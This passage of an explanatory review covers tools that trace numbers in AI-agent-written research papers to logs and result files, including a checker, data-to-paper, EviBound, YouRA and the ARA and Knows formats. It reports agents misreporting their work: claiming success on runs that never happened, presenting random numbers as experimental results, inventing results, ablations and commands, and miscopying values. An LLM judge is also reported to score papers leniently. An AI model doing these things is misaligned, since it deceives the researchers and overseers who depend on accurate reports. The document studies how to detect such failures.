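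Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were somewhere in the files. The team had deliberately oversampled numbers that were easy to trace. After correcting for this, they estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were in the files.

Some of these errors look like copying from the wrong line. One paper credited its new method with a fidelity of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline. Another reported a standard deviation from a different experiment as the method's error. Other matches look like coincidence. One paper said a method multiplied the number of CNOT gates, a basic quantum operation, by 1.57, but the matching log entry showed that one step took 1.57 seconds.

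Result files contain so many numbers that a wrong value can match one by chance. To test this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues raised numbers from the papers by seven units in the last decimal place, and 88% of these deliberately wrong values also appeared in the files. An invented number might match less often, since the altered values were close to real results, but it would still have a good chance of matching something, and an annotator might then label it as misattributed. The four-in-five figure is therefore weak evidence about how the errors arose. The individual examples are more convincing, because an invented number for a method would rarely match its own baseline's result by chance.

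A missing source also doesn't prove that an agent invented a number. The agents quoted some of the six unsourced numbers from earlier papers, and they may have calculated others while writing without saving them.

### Why searching the files for a number isn't enough

Suppose a lab trained the LeafSort-40 network with five seeds and got accuracies of 81.4%, 82.0%, 84.6%, 82.5% and 84.0%. The average is 82.9%, but the paper reports the third seed's 84.6% as the average. A program that searches the files for 84.6 will find it and approve the sentence, although the claimed gain over the baseline's 81.2% is twice the real one.

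A search tells us less as the files grow. There are only 1,000 percentages with one decimal place from 0.0 to 99.9. If the files contain 3,000 such percentages, spread at random, the chance that a particular one appears at least once is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1000}\right)^{3000} \approx 95\%.$$

A plain search did about as badly on real results, which aren't spread at random. It accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' development sample and 87% in their held-out test sample.

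### How the checker works

Their checker extracts every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It keeps the words around each one, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table. It then searches the files the experiments produced, such as logs and results tables, for candidate sources, excluding the agent's own prose and code. A number in these files is a candidate if it rounds to the number in the paper and isn't part of a large block of raw data.

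Next, the checker scores how well each candidate's label fits the sentence. If $C$ is the set of relevant words around the number and $E$ is the set of words that identify the entry, the score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}.$$

Shared words raise the score, and long, general labels lower it. Suppose the sentence about LeafSort-40 has eight relevant words, and the third seed's result has the label "gated, seed3, test, accuracy". Three of the label's four words are in the sentence, and the sentence and label together contain nine different words, so the score is $3/(\sqrt{9}\times\sqrt{8})$, or 0.35. This candidate passes the threshold of 0.12. A log line giving a running time of 84.6 seconds would probably share no words with the sentence and score zero.

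A number can score high by chance, so the checker repeats the calculation with ten decoys, which are wrong numbers close to the reported one. For 84.6, the decoys run from 83.6 to 85.6 in steps of 0.2, leaving out 84.6. One of them, 84.0, is also the fifth seed's result. That result's label also shares three words with the sentence, so 84.0 scores 0.35, the same as 84.6. The checker certifies a number only if it scores higher than every decoy, so it would leave 84.6 for a person to check.

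That is the right outcome, but it depends on luck. If the fifth seed had scored 83.9%, no decoy would have matched it, and the checker would have certified the false average. The checker starts from entries with the right value and tests whether their labels fit, instead of finding the entry with the best label and testing its value.

The two tests guard against different errors. In the labelled sample, the context score raised the share of accepted numbers that were traceable from 77% to 92%. The decoys didn't raise that share further, but they reduced the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

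### What "not verified" means

Annotators judged that 78 of the 85 numbers the checker certified were traceable. The team had fixed the checker's settings before labelling anything, so it could not have tuned them to the labels. In the papers the team held out for the final test, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. But the checker is so strict that it certified only about 23% of all the numbers.

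The annotators traced 80 of the 126 numbers that the checker did not certify, so rejecting all 126 would remove those 80 supported numbers along with the 46 unsupported ones. The team looked at 37 of the supported numbers that the checker had missed. For 13 of them, the checker had found the right entry but the score fell just short, typically because the sentence reported several numbers at once. For another 18, a different entry with the same value scored higher than the right one.

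The checker also ignores whole numbers, because most of them are counts or years. It would miss some plain misstatements that the benchmark's judge found, such as a claim of 400 training epochs (passes through the training data) when the logs show 320. It doesn't compare the code with the description of the method either. Papers in the benchmark failed 52% of the criteria for that comparison and 38% of those for traceable numbers.

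### Could a language model do the checking?

Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same extracts and labelling guide as the annotators. The table covers the 129 numbers that weren't used to tune any of the methods. Of these, 94 were traceable.

| Method | Numbers accepted | Traceable among those | Share of traceable numbers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere in the files | 127 | 94 | 100% |
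| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 97% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 54% |
| Checker and Claude both accept | 52 | 51 | 54% |

Across all 211 numbers, Claude accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones and the checker accepted 7, but Claude also accepted almost twice as many supported numbers. In the table, both were right about 89% of the time when they accepted a number.

All 19 of Claude's errors were misattributed numbers, the worst kind of error for this task. But of the 52 numbers that both Claude and the checker accepted, only one was wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using a language model to sort the rest for human review. That seems sensible, though the language model wouldn't replace the checker's search, which picked the entries Claude saw.

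The team then ran the checker on 99 papers from the benchmark. It certified 76% of the numbers for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other agents. The team attributes this gap to how traceable the numbers are, not to how easy the files are to read, because in the labelled sample the checker found about half of the traceable numbers both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the other agents combined.

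This argument doesn't work. The team sampled certified and uncertified numbers in roughly fixed proportions, which pulls those two figures together. The checker finds only about a third of traceable numbers overall, so to certify 76% of GPT-6 Astra's, it must have found far more of them than usual. Part of the gap must therefore come from how clearly the agents label their results.

### Two judges, two pass rates

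The checker can't determine whether a whole paper passes an integrity audit, so benchmarks use LLM judges for that. Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 papers that GPT-6 Astra had graded. It passed seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed, so the number of passes rose from 6 to 12.

The two judges agreed on 81% of the individual integrity criteria. That sounds high, but both passed most criteria, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

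$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa was 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 70% agreement. The two annotators who labelled the numbers did much better, with a kappa of 0.89 after one of them had corrected four labels that broke the written rules and 0.75 before.

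On the few papers that Claude graded more than once, it almost always repeated its decisions, and GPT-6 Astra was nearly as consistent, so more runs by the same judge wouldn't settle their disagreement. Nobody has gone through the 438 criteria on which the two disagreed, so we don't know which is closer to an expert's view. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, which could reflect a bias towards its own company's models, but with so few papers it could easily be chance. The judges also ran in different software with different access to the files. A pass rate from a single judge is therefore hard to interpret.

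### Letting a script fill in the numbers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues think that inserting values directly from result files, instead of having agents copy them by hand, would remove most of the misattributed numbers they saw. In a script-filled manuscript, the analysis code saves each result under a name, such as "gated mean test accuracy", and the source text of the paper contains that name in place of the number. A script replaces the names with values when it builds the paper, and it can stop the build if a name has no saved value. Some of the agents in the benchmark already inserted computed values in a similar way.

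A script is especially useful if the data change. Lee's study of Korean abstracts was in its eighth version by September 2026. A first download had missed records, particularly from 2018 and 2021, so Lee completed the collection and computed the results on the full set. The study's abstract alone contains about 20 numbers. A script would update all of them when the data change. An author who typed them by hand would have to find and replace each one, and any she missed would be a real result from the wrong dataset.

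Scripts can't correct a wrong name. If someone puts the third seed's result in a sentence about the average of five, the LeafSort-40 paper will report 84.6% again, though the mistake is easier to notice because the source text has "seed 3" in a sentence about an average. Scripts also don't update the words around a number, so a paper may still say accuracy "rose" after the corrected result has fallen below the baseline.

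### data-to-paper: a link for every number

*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes data-to-paper, a research agent that must give the source of every number in its results section. The agent receives a dataset, chooses a hypothesis, writes and runs the analysis, and drafts the paper. It used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old, but the method of tracing numbers doesn't depend on them.

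Before the model writes the results section, the program labels every number in the earlier output. The model must attach the matching label to each number it writes. To report a number that isn't in the output, it must supply a formula and an explanation. For example, a statistical analysis might produce a coefficient of 0.47 when the paper should report an odds ratio, which is $e^{0.47}$, or about 1.6. The program does the arithmetic and lists the formula in an appendix. It also checks the whole section and returns it to the model if a number has no label or the wrong one. A reader of the finished paper can click on a number and follow it to the formula, the table, the output file and finally the lines of code that produced it.

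The model is also instructed to write "[unknown]" when a number is missing. When the program detects this, it abandons the whole project, which is drastic but better than including an invented number.

The team checked ten papers that the system had written about two public datasets, one on health and one on Twitter interactions between members of the US Congress. All the tables matched the analysis, but two papers had serious errors. One drew conclusions that went beyond its analysis, and the other analysed its data wrongly.

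The team also asked the system to repeat a published study that compared ways of predicting how deep to place a child's breathing tube. 90% of the papers contained errors when the system was given the study's original goal, which involved several machine-learning models. The share fell to 10–20% when there were fewer models to compare. In three further runs on the original goal, two or three one-sentence comments from a person were enough to produce an accurate paper.

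The system wrote most of these papers before the team added the links, so the error rates don't show how well linking works. A fair test would count the wrong numbers in papers written with and without links. Links could hardly have prevented the errors in the two bad papers about public datasets, because the numbers in those papers already matched the code's output.

### EviBound: no claim without a recorded run

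An agent may also claim to have finished a task that it never ran. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system that tries to block such claims with two gates. Before any code runs, the agent has to list the evidence that would prove success, including a run identifier, the files the run should produce and an allowed range for each result. The first gate rejects vague entries and placeholders. After the run, the second gate searches MLflow, a program that records machine-learning experiments, to confirm that the run exists, finished and saved the promised files.

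Chen tested the system once on each of eight small tasks, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without gates, the agent claimed success on all eight, but Chen found the required evidence for none of them. With only the second gate, Chen counted two of the eight claims as hallucinated. With both gates, Chen counted none, since seven tasks passed and the first gate blocked the other. The gates added about two minutes to a total running time of 24 minutes.

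These results are weaker than they look. The agent without gates didn't have to log its work in MLflow, so the missing records don't prove that it did nothing. There were two supposed hallucinations with one gate, but Chen writes that the gate correctly blocked the claims after the run. The first gate therefore saved computing time but didn't stop any additional false claims. Chen argues that one attempt per task is enough because a record either exists or doesn't, but an agent might save its work on one attempt and fail to on the next.

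EviBound also doesn't check that the number in the report matches the number in the record. The second gate checks results only if the list of evidence requires it, and then it checks only that the logged value falls within an allowed range. Chen's example of a false claim is a report of 94.3% accuracy when the results file shows 76.2%. That report can pass if the range includes 76.2%. When a result falls outside the range, the system goes back to revise the list, so the agent could widen the range. EviBound is best at catching claims about runs that left no record.

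### YouRA: a record for the whole project

*YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) aims to keep a research agent from losing track during a long project. The agent keeps a file of its hypotheses, the tests each must pass, the results, failed ideas and where the evidence is stored. Every stage reads this file instead of relying on a long conversation. A second model, GPT-5.2, uses the file to decide whether the agent should continue, repair something or start again. After each experiment, a detector checks for mock data and hard-coded results. Before the paper is final, another review compares it with the file.

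Woo and colleagues compared YouRA with AI Scientist v2, the template-free version of The AI Scientist, and with MLR-Agent, the system that comes with MLR-Bench. Each system wrote 30 papers, covering ten tasks with each of three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6). Four LLM judges then flagged possible hallucinations. People checked 90 of the flags for each system and confirmed about three-quarters of them. The team used these checks to estimate how many of all the flags were right.

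| | YouRA | AI Scientist v2 | MLR-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers based on real data | 27 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Hallucinations flagged | 420 | 413 | 552 |
| Estimated real hallucinations | 317 | 298 | 429 |

YouRA did better than MLR-Agent on both measures. It also used real data more often than AI Scientist v2, but the study doesn't show a difference in hallucinations between the two. YouRA's estimated count was 19 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 45 lower to 86 higher.

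An agent can run an experiment on real data and still describe it wrongly. When the judges flagged a hallucinated method, people confirmed the error in 92 of 102 cases, a higher rate than for any other type. YouRA's record contains the hypotheses and evidence, but the model writes the sentences freely and, unlike in data-to-paper, doesn't have to attach a source to each number. This might explain why the record didn't help more, though the study doesn't test it.

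Removing the record lowered the LLM judges' overall score by about one point out of ten with each of the three models. This is fair evidence that the record helps with something, but the score doesn't measure how many claims were false. The comparison with other systems can't isolate the record's effect, because YouRA also had more tools and a second model to direct the work.

### Where a number came from, and whether it is right

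A complete chain from sentence to log shows where a number came from, but it doesn't establish that the experiment was sound. In the plasma task where Claude Opus 4.8 divided its errors by the wrong frequency, the reported 1.73% matched the log exactly. A checker could confirm that match and a script could insert the number correctly every time, but the calculation would still be wrong.

How far back the chain goes also matters. When Kimi Code generated the results of its "runs" by drawing random numbers, its result files could still agree perfectly with its paper. The checker by Alfaqeeh and colleagues stops at the result files, so those numbers could pass. Links like those in data-to-paper could lead a reader to the lines of code that drew the random numbers, but the reader would still have to read them and recognise the problem.

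Claims without numbers are harder to tie to evidence. An author could link the LeafSort-40 paper's claim about why accuracy improved to a real run without the gate, and every number in that run could be correct. But if nobody ran the fairer comparison, which uses a network of equal size, nothing in the files supports the claim.

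## Should structured, executable records replace the paper?

A reader of the LeafSort-40 paper would notice the missing comparison sooner if the paper came with a list naming the experiment behind each claim. Researchers have proposed several formats that include such a list. Some of these formats would attach it to the paper as an extra file. Others would make a structured record the main product of research, and software would write a paper from it for anyone who wants one.

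### Why earlier formats stayed small

A nanopublication states one finding, such as a link between a gene and a disease, in a form software can process, and records where the statement came from. The format dates from around 2010. RO-Crate is a standard for packaging a study's data, code and other files with a description of each. An executable notebook combines text, code and output in one document, so a reader can rerun the code that drew a figure.

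Each of these formats supplies something a PDF lacks, but none ties every claim in a paper to the code that tests it. A nanopublication contains no code, and RO-Crate does not map claims to commands. A researcher can run a notebook's blocks of code in any order, or edit one after running it, so the output may not match the code above it.

Yu and Wang (2026), in *Knows*, blame the limited use of nanopublications on the effort of writing them in RDF, a formal language for linked data. Canedo (2026), in *paper.json*, argues more generally that authors will ignore any convention that requires new tools or registration on a platform. Liu and colleagues think journals for negative results failed because documenting such results was extra work that nobody rewarded. All three explanations come from people proposing new formats, and none of them measured why authors stayed away. But the explanations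 are plausible, since authors would do the work and other people would get most of the benefit. Notebooks became popular as a working tool, probably because they help the person writing them, yet few researchers submit one instead of a paper.

Proponents of the new formats think language models change this calculation. An agent can write most of the record, and other agents will read it.

### The four layers of an Agent-Native Research Artifact

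The most ambitious proposal is the Agent-Native Research Artifact, or ARA, which Liu and colleagues published in April 2026. It is a folder of text files and code, with a short index that lets an agent decide whether the rest is worth reading.

The first layer holds the claims and the reasoning behind them. Each claim has a statement, a status such as "hypothesis" or "supported", a description of what would disprove it, and pointers to the experiments that test it. Other files define terms, describe the experiments and explain how the work depends on earlier research.

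The second layer holds the code, the settings and a description of the computing environment. If the contribution is an algorithm, the ARA may include only its core, assuming that an agent can write the rest. Leaving out the rest seems risky because, when Salunkhe and colleagues had agents reproduce NeurIPS papers, most of the successful attempts ran the authors' own main script.

The third layer is a graph of the researchers' questions, decisions, experiments, changes of direction and dead ends. For each dead end, it gives the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. To show what papers leave out, Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 agent runs published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Runs that fell short of a reference score accounted for 90.2% of the cost. Those runs weren't necessarily wasted, but an agent that can't see them may repeat the same mistakes.

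The fourth layer holds the evidence, which consists of result tables and logs. Exact results belong only in this layer, so a venue can give a checking agent the plan and the code but withhold the results.

### From a claim to its result file

He, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Prose to Properties*, follow a claim through an ARA made from *LCA-on-the-Line*, a machine-learning paper in PaperBench. *LCA-on-the-Line* is about predicting how well image classifiers will do on unusual pictures, such as sketches. The obvious predictor is a classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures. The alternative, LCA distance, measures how far the classifier's mistakes are from the right answer in a tree of categories, so mistaking a husky for a wolf counts as a smaller mistake than mistaking it for a truck.

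Claim C01 is that LCA distance is the better predictor on four named datasets. Its entry points to an experiment. The format requires the experiment's entry to give the set-up, procedure and expected direction of the result, but not the numbers. A table in the evidence folder gives the numbers, which show how strongly each predictor correlates with accuracy on the unusual pictures.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | LCA distance |
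|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 0.522 | 0.956 |
| ImageNet-S | 0.275 | 0.903 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.140 | 0.883 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.094 | 0.839 |
| ImageNet-v2 (excluded from the claim) | 0.980 | 0.582 |

The comparison holds on all four datasets that C01 names. It reverses on ImageNet-v2, but C01 excludes that dataset, so a program that tested every row would wrongly reject the claim. The ARA can't show whether the exclusion was justified, but anyone who follows the link will see that the dataset was excluded.

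### Who fills in the record?

Liu and colleagues built two tools so that researchers don't have to write all this by hand. Both are sets of instructions for a coding agent.

The Live Research Manager is for researchers who work with an agent throughout a project. At the end of each session, it reviews the conversation, code changes and results, picks out events such as decisions and failed experiments, and files them in the right layer. It labels each entry as the researcher's idea, the agent's suggestion, something the agent did, or a suggestion the researcher revised.

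Observations stay in a holding folder until there is a sign that the researcher considers them settled. The sign can be explicit agreement or the result of a linked experiment. It can also be that the researcher has changed the subject, left no question open and not come back to it within five turns of the conversation. This last sign seems a poor reason to promote an observation, because people also drop a subject when they are stuck.

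The team kept a record of its own project in this way, and the excerpts make a good case for recording dead ends. According to one log entry, an agent completed 1 of 10 tasks with an early ARA containing pseudocode, and all 10 with a second version containing real code. Another entry records that an agent with the ordinary paper had beaten one with the ARA, and includes a suggestion to move some settings to a different folder and try again. So the team revised at least one ARA after seeing an agent do badly with it, which readers need to know when they judge the test results.

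The ARA Compiler converts existing papers and any accompanying code or logs. It strips out the narrative, lists the claims, extracts the code and settings, and reconstructs the graph of what the researchers tried. It can't recover anything the sources omit. Its instructions forbid inventing results, but they also require the graph to have at least eight entries, including a dead end. Many papers don't mention any dead ends, so the model could invent one to meet the requirement, as The AI Scientist invented ablation studies when its prompt demanded them.

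### Three levels of review

Liu and colleagues propose three automated checks before human review. The first takes seconds and confirms that every required field is present and every link works. In the second, a language model reads the ARA and judges whether the cited experiments support the claims. A causal claim, for example, needs an experiment that isolates the cause, so this check should flag the missing comparison in the LeafSort-40 paper. In the third, an agent reruns small versions of the main experiments without seeing the reported results. Human reviewers then judge whether the work is new and important.

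The team tested the second level by planting five errors in each of 23 ARAs. The model found 95 of the 115. It caught every claim that cited a non-existent experiment and every claim broadened beyond its evidence, but only 5 of 23 experiments that pointed to a non-existent claim. The first level could catch links to non-existent experiments or claims without a language model. None of the planted errors was a wrong number with a working link, so the test doesn't show whether the model would notice one.

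The model also scored too leniently. For 17 of the 23 ARAs, it rounded its average score up just enough to recommend acceptance, although each contained five planted errors. Liu and colleagues sensibly suggest that models should list the faults and a fixed calculation should determine the verdict.

The paper counts its reproduction experiment as the test of the third level. But the agents had access to the evidence folder, so the experiment didn't test the rule about withholding results.

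### Do agents do better with an ARA?

The team that designed the format also ran the main tests. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 450 questions using either an ARA or the ordinary materials, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers. The questions covered 23 PaperBench papers and seven tasks from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering problems. For the papers, the ordinary materials were the PDF and, for 15 of them, the authors' code. The RE-Bench tasks had no published papers, so a language model wrote paper-style accounts of their official solutions to use instead.

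| Type of question | Questions | Ordinary materials | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the papers | 230 | 89.8% | 96.7% |
| Basic facts about the RE-Bench tasks | 70 | 51.4% | 92.1% |
| Settings and details of the papers | 115 | 67.8% | 92.6% |
| Failed attempts at the RE-Bench tasks | 35 | 15.7% | 81.4% |
| All | 450 | 72.4% | 93.7% |

Most of this gain probably comes from extra information. The team compiled the PaperBench ARAs from the PDF, the code and PaperBench's expert list of requirements, which contains many settings that the papers leave out. The RE-Bench ARAs included logs of earlier attempts. The agents with ordinary materials saw neither the list nor the logs. The first row is the fairest comparison, and it accounts for only about 3.5 of the 21.3 percentage points. To measure the effect of structure, the team would have needed to give the other agents the same information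 in a plain appendix.

The same problem affects the reproduction test, in which agents attempted 150 tasks from 15 papers. The ARA raised the success rate from 57.4% to 64.4%, with harder tasks counting for more. But the expert requirements that had gone into the ARAs were also the basis for scoring, so an agent with an ARA had some advance information about how its work would be graded.

The reported results are also not entirely consistent. In the text, Liu and colleagues count eight wins for the ARA, five ties and two losses. Their table of results by paper has seven clear wins and three losses of five points or more. For one of those losses, on a paper the team calls "ftrl", they report a 6.1-point advantage for the ARA in the text but a 5.8-point deficit in the table.

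The statistics have similar problems. The team reports a p-value of 0.039 for eight wins against two losses. If both formats were equally good, the chance of a split at least that uneven in either direction would be

$$2 \times \frac{45 + 10 + 1}{2^{10}} \approx 0.11.$$

The paper also reports a p-value of 0.028 from a signed-rank test, which accounts for the size of each difference, but the scores in the table give about 0.12. The ARA may well help with reproduction, but this evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. An ARA is supposed to prevent mismatches like these between text and results.

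Neither format stopped agents from making up results. It happened in two runs with the ordinary materials and one with an ARA.

### When a record of failures helps

In the last test, agents tried to improve on the official solutions to five RE-Bench tasks. Each had up to eight hours and $50 of model use. Agents with an ARA could read about earlier failures and partial successes, but not about any attempt that had beaten the official solution.

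Agents with an ARA made useful progress sooner on all five tasks. One task was to build a program that solves coding problems in Rust by calling an older, weaker model. The ARA contained a warning that rewording the prompts had never got far, and a suggestion to write a library of solutions by hand. The agent with the ARA adopted this plan within ten minutes, while the other agent spent about six hours on prompts before it had the same idea. On another task, the agent without an ARA tried an approach, gave it up, and tried it again more than five hours later because it had forgotten that the approach had failed.

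With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents with an ARA finished ahead on three tasks and behind on two. In one of those two, which was to speed up a calculation on a graphics processor, the agent with the ARA stuck to a design recommended in the record, while the other compressed the input using a method that wasn't in the record. With the older Sonnet 4.5, the agents with an ARA won both of the tasks they had lost with Sonnet 4.6. Liu and colleagues conclude that a record helps most when the agent couldn't have found better ideas itself. This is a reasonable guess, but there was little repetition, and a second run might have reversed some results.

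### Keeping the paper and adding a file

Yu and Wang leave the paper as it is and add a Knows file, written in YAML, a simple text format for structured data. The file lists the paper's claims, assumptions and limitations, the evidence for each, and how they relate. They tested Knows with 140 questions on 20 classic papers from 14 disciplines.

| Model | Correct with the PDF | Correct with the Knows file |
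|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 19% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 25% | 67% |
| MiMO-V2-Flash | 76% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54% | 54% |
| MiMO-V2-Pro | 85% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 51% | 61% |

The two smallest models did much better with the file, mainly because they can't handle long documents. A plain summary of the same length might have helped them just as much. The four larger models did slightly worse with the file on average, though it gave them far less text to process. Five of the six models did best when they could read the file first and then consult the PDF if necessary, which is an argument for keeping both.

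Claude Opus wrote both the files and the questions, which probably favours the files, as Yu and Wang acknowledge. They also report that their online hub has indexed over ten thousand publications, and treat this as evidence that the format is ready for wide use. But an index can grow without any authors adopting the format, so a better measure would be how many authors write a file for their own paper.

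Canedo's paper.json is simpler still. It numbers each claim, lists things the paper does not claim, and gives the exact command that produces each figure. He estimates that an author could write a basic version by hand in under an hour. The list of non-claims is a good idea because writing one for the LeafSort-40 paper might reveal the missing comparison.

In a pilot with five papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find the command for reproducing a result. One paper named its evaluation framework and linked to its code but did not give the command, so the model made up a plausible one that doesn't exist. When it had the paper.json file, it copied the right command. Canedo says the pilot is too small to support any numerical conclusion.

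### Structure does not make a claim true

A language model can fill in these formats as fluently as a paper template. When Kimi Code drew random numbers and presented them as results, it could as easily have written an ARA with a falsifiable claim, an experiment plan and a working link to the table of random numbers. Yu and Wang tested their checking program by planting errors in Knows files. It caught all 15 deleted limitations, because the deletions broke links, but none of the 10 wrong numbers or 8 inflated confidence ratings. They warn that well-formed files with invented numbers could spread misinformation on a large scale. Canedo thinks an inaccurate file is worse than none because agents will trust it.

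Proponents can reply that a structured claim is at least easier to test. A study by He and colleagues provides some evidence for this, although it isn't independent, because Jiachen Liu worked on both the study and the ARA. The study's program, ARATest, requires someone, usually an agent, to state exactly which numbers a claim compares and on which cases. Fixed code then compares them.

They tried it on 243 claims from 33 ARAs. Only 54 could be faithfully expressed in this form and linked to evidence. Of these, 32 held, 8 failed and 14 remained undecided. Four of the failures came from the original papers, including two numerical errors that the papers' authors confirmed. One paper reported that its method trained 8.4 times faster than a rival, but the times in its table, 5,128.3 and 592.1, give a ratio of 8.7.

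The other four failures came from the ARAs. In a separate check, He and colleagues found that the compiler had swapped two column headings in a table, which made a correct claim look inconsistent. If the ARA had replaced the paper, a reader would have had no original to compare it with.

ARATest can't yet test most claims. It could link 22% of them to evidence, and that share may be lower for new papers because He and colleagues designed it around these ones. Still, such checks are probably the strongest argument for structured records, because anyone who knows which two numbers to divide can find the error in the training times without trusting the record.

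### Fields, effort and judgement

The ARA has been tested only in machine learning, where an agent can rerun most experiments. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the format may not suit laboratory science or theory. A historian's argument has evidence but no code, and breaking it into separate claims might lose the reasoning that connects them. Knows has been tested in more fields, with mixed results. The two strongest models scored 31 points lower on philosophy with a Knows file than with the PDF, though on only eight questions. More detailed files improved scores on many of the papers where models had done badly, so the low scores were partly due to a lack of detail in the first files.

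Records also take effort to make and maintain. The Live Research Manager reduces this effort, but only for people who do their research in conversation with an agent. Everyone else would have to write the files by hand or compile them from a finished paper, which would carry over the paper's omissions. Software goes out of date, so someone has to keep an ARA working. Of the six ARAs that He and colleagues considered for their experiments on fresh runs, only two had code that they could run to reproduce a reported value. Some of the others failed for practical reasons, such as unavailable hardware or a missing licence.

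Privacy is another obstacle. A full log of a project may contain confidential data or remarks that a researcher wouldn't want to publish, and the ARA doesn't yet have detailed controls over who can see which part.

A narrative also helps people judge whether research matters, because it explains why a question is worth asking and how confident the authors are in the answer. Liu and colleagues agree that people should make this judgement, and suggest that an agent could turn the record into a paper, a video or slides for each reader. But the agent could exaggerate the results or leave out a limitation when writing a paper, so someone would have to check the new text against the record. Two reviewers might also read different versions and disagree about claims that only one of them had seen.

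The ARA format makes this harder by replacing hedges with labels such as "supported". A label may not preserve the difference between "suggests" and "confirms", which can be the most important part of a conclusion.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends ARAs as companions to ordinary reports, not replacements. It warns that human experts may be unable to read long agent logs, so relying mainly on such records could weaken human oversight. Keeping both seems better for now, because agents would get most of the benefits from a companion record, and authors would still have to put their names to one fixed account of what they found.
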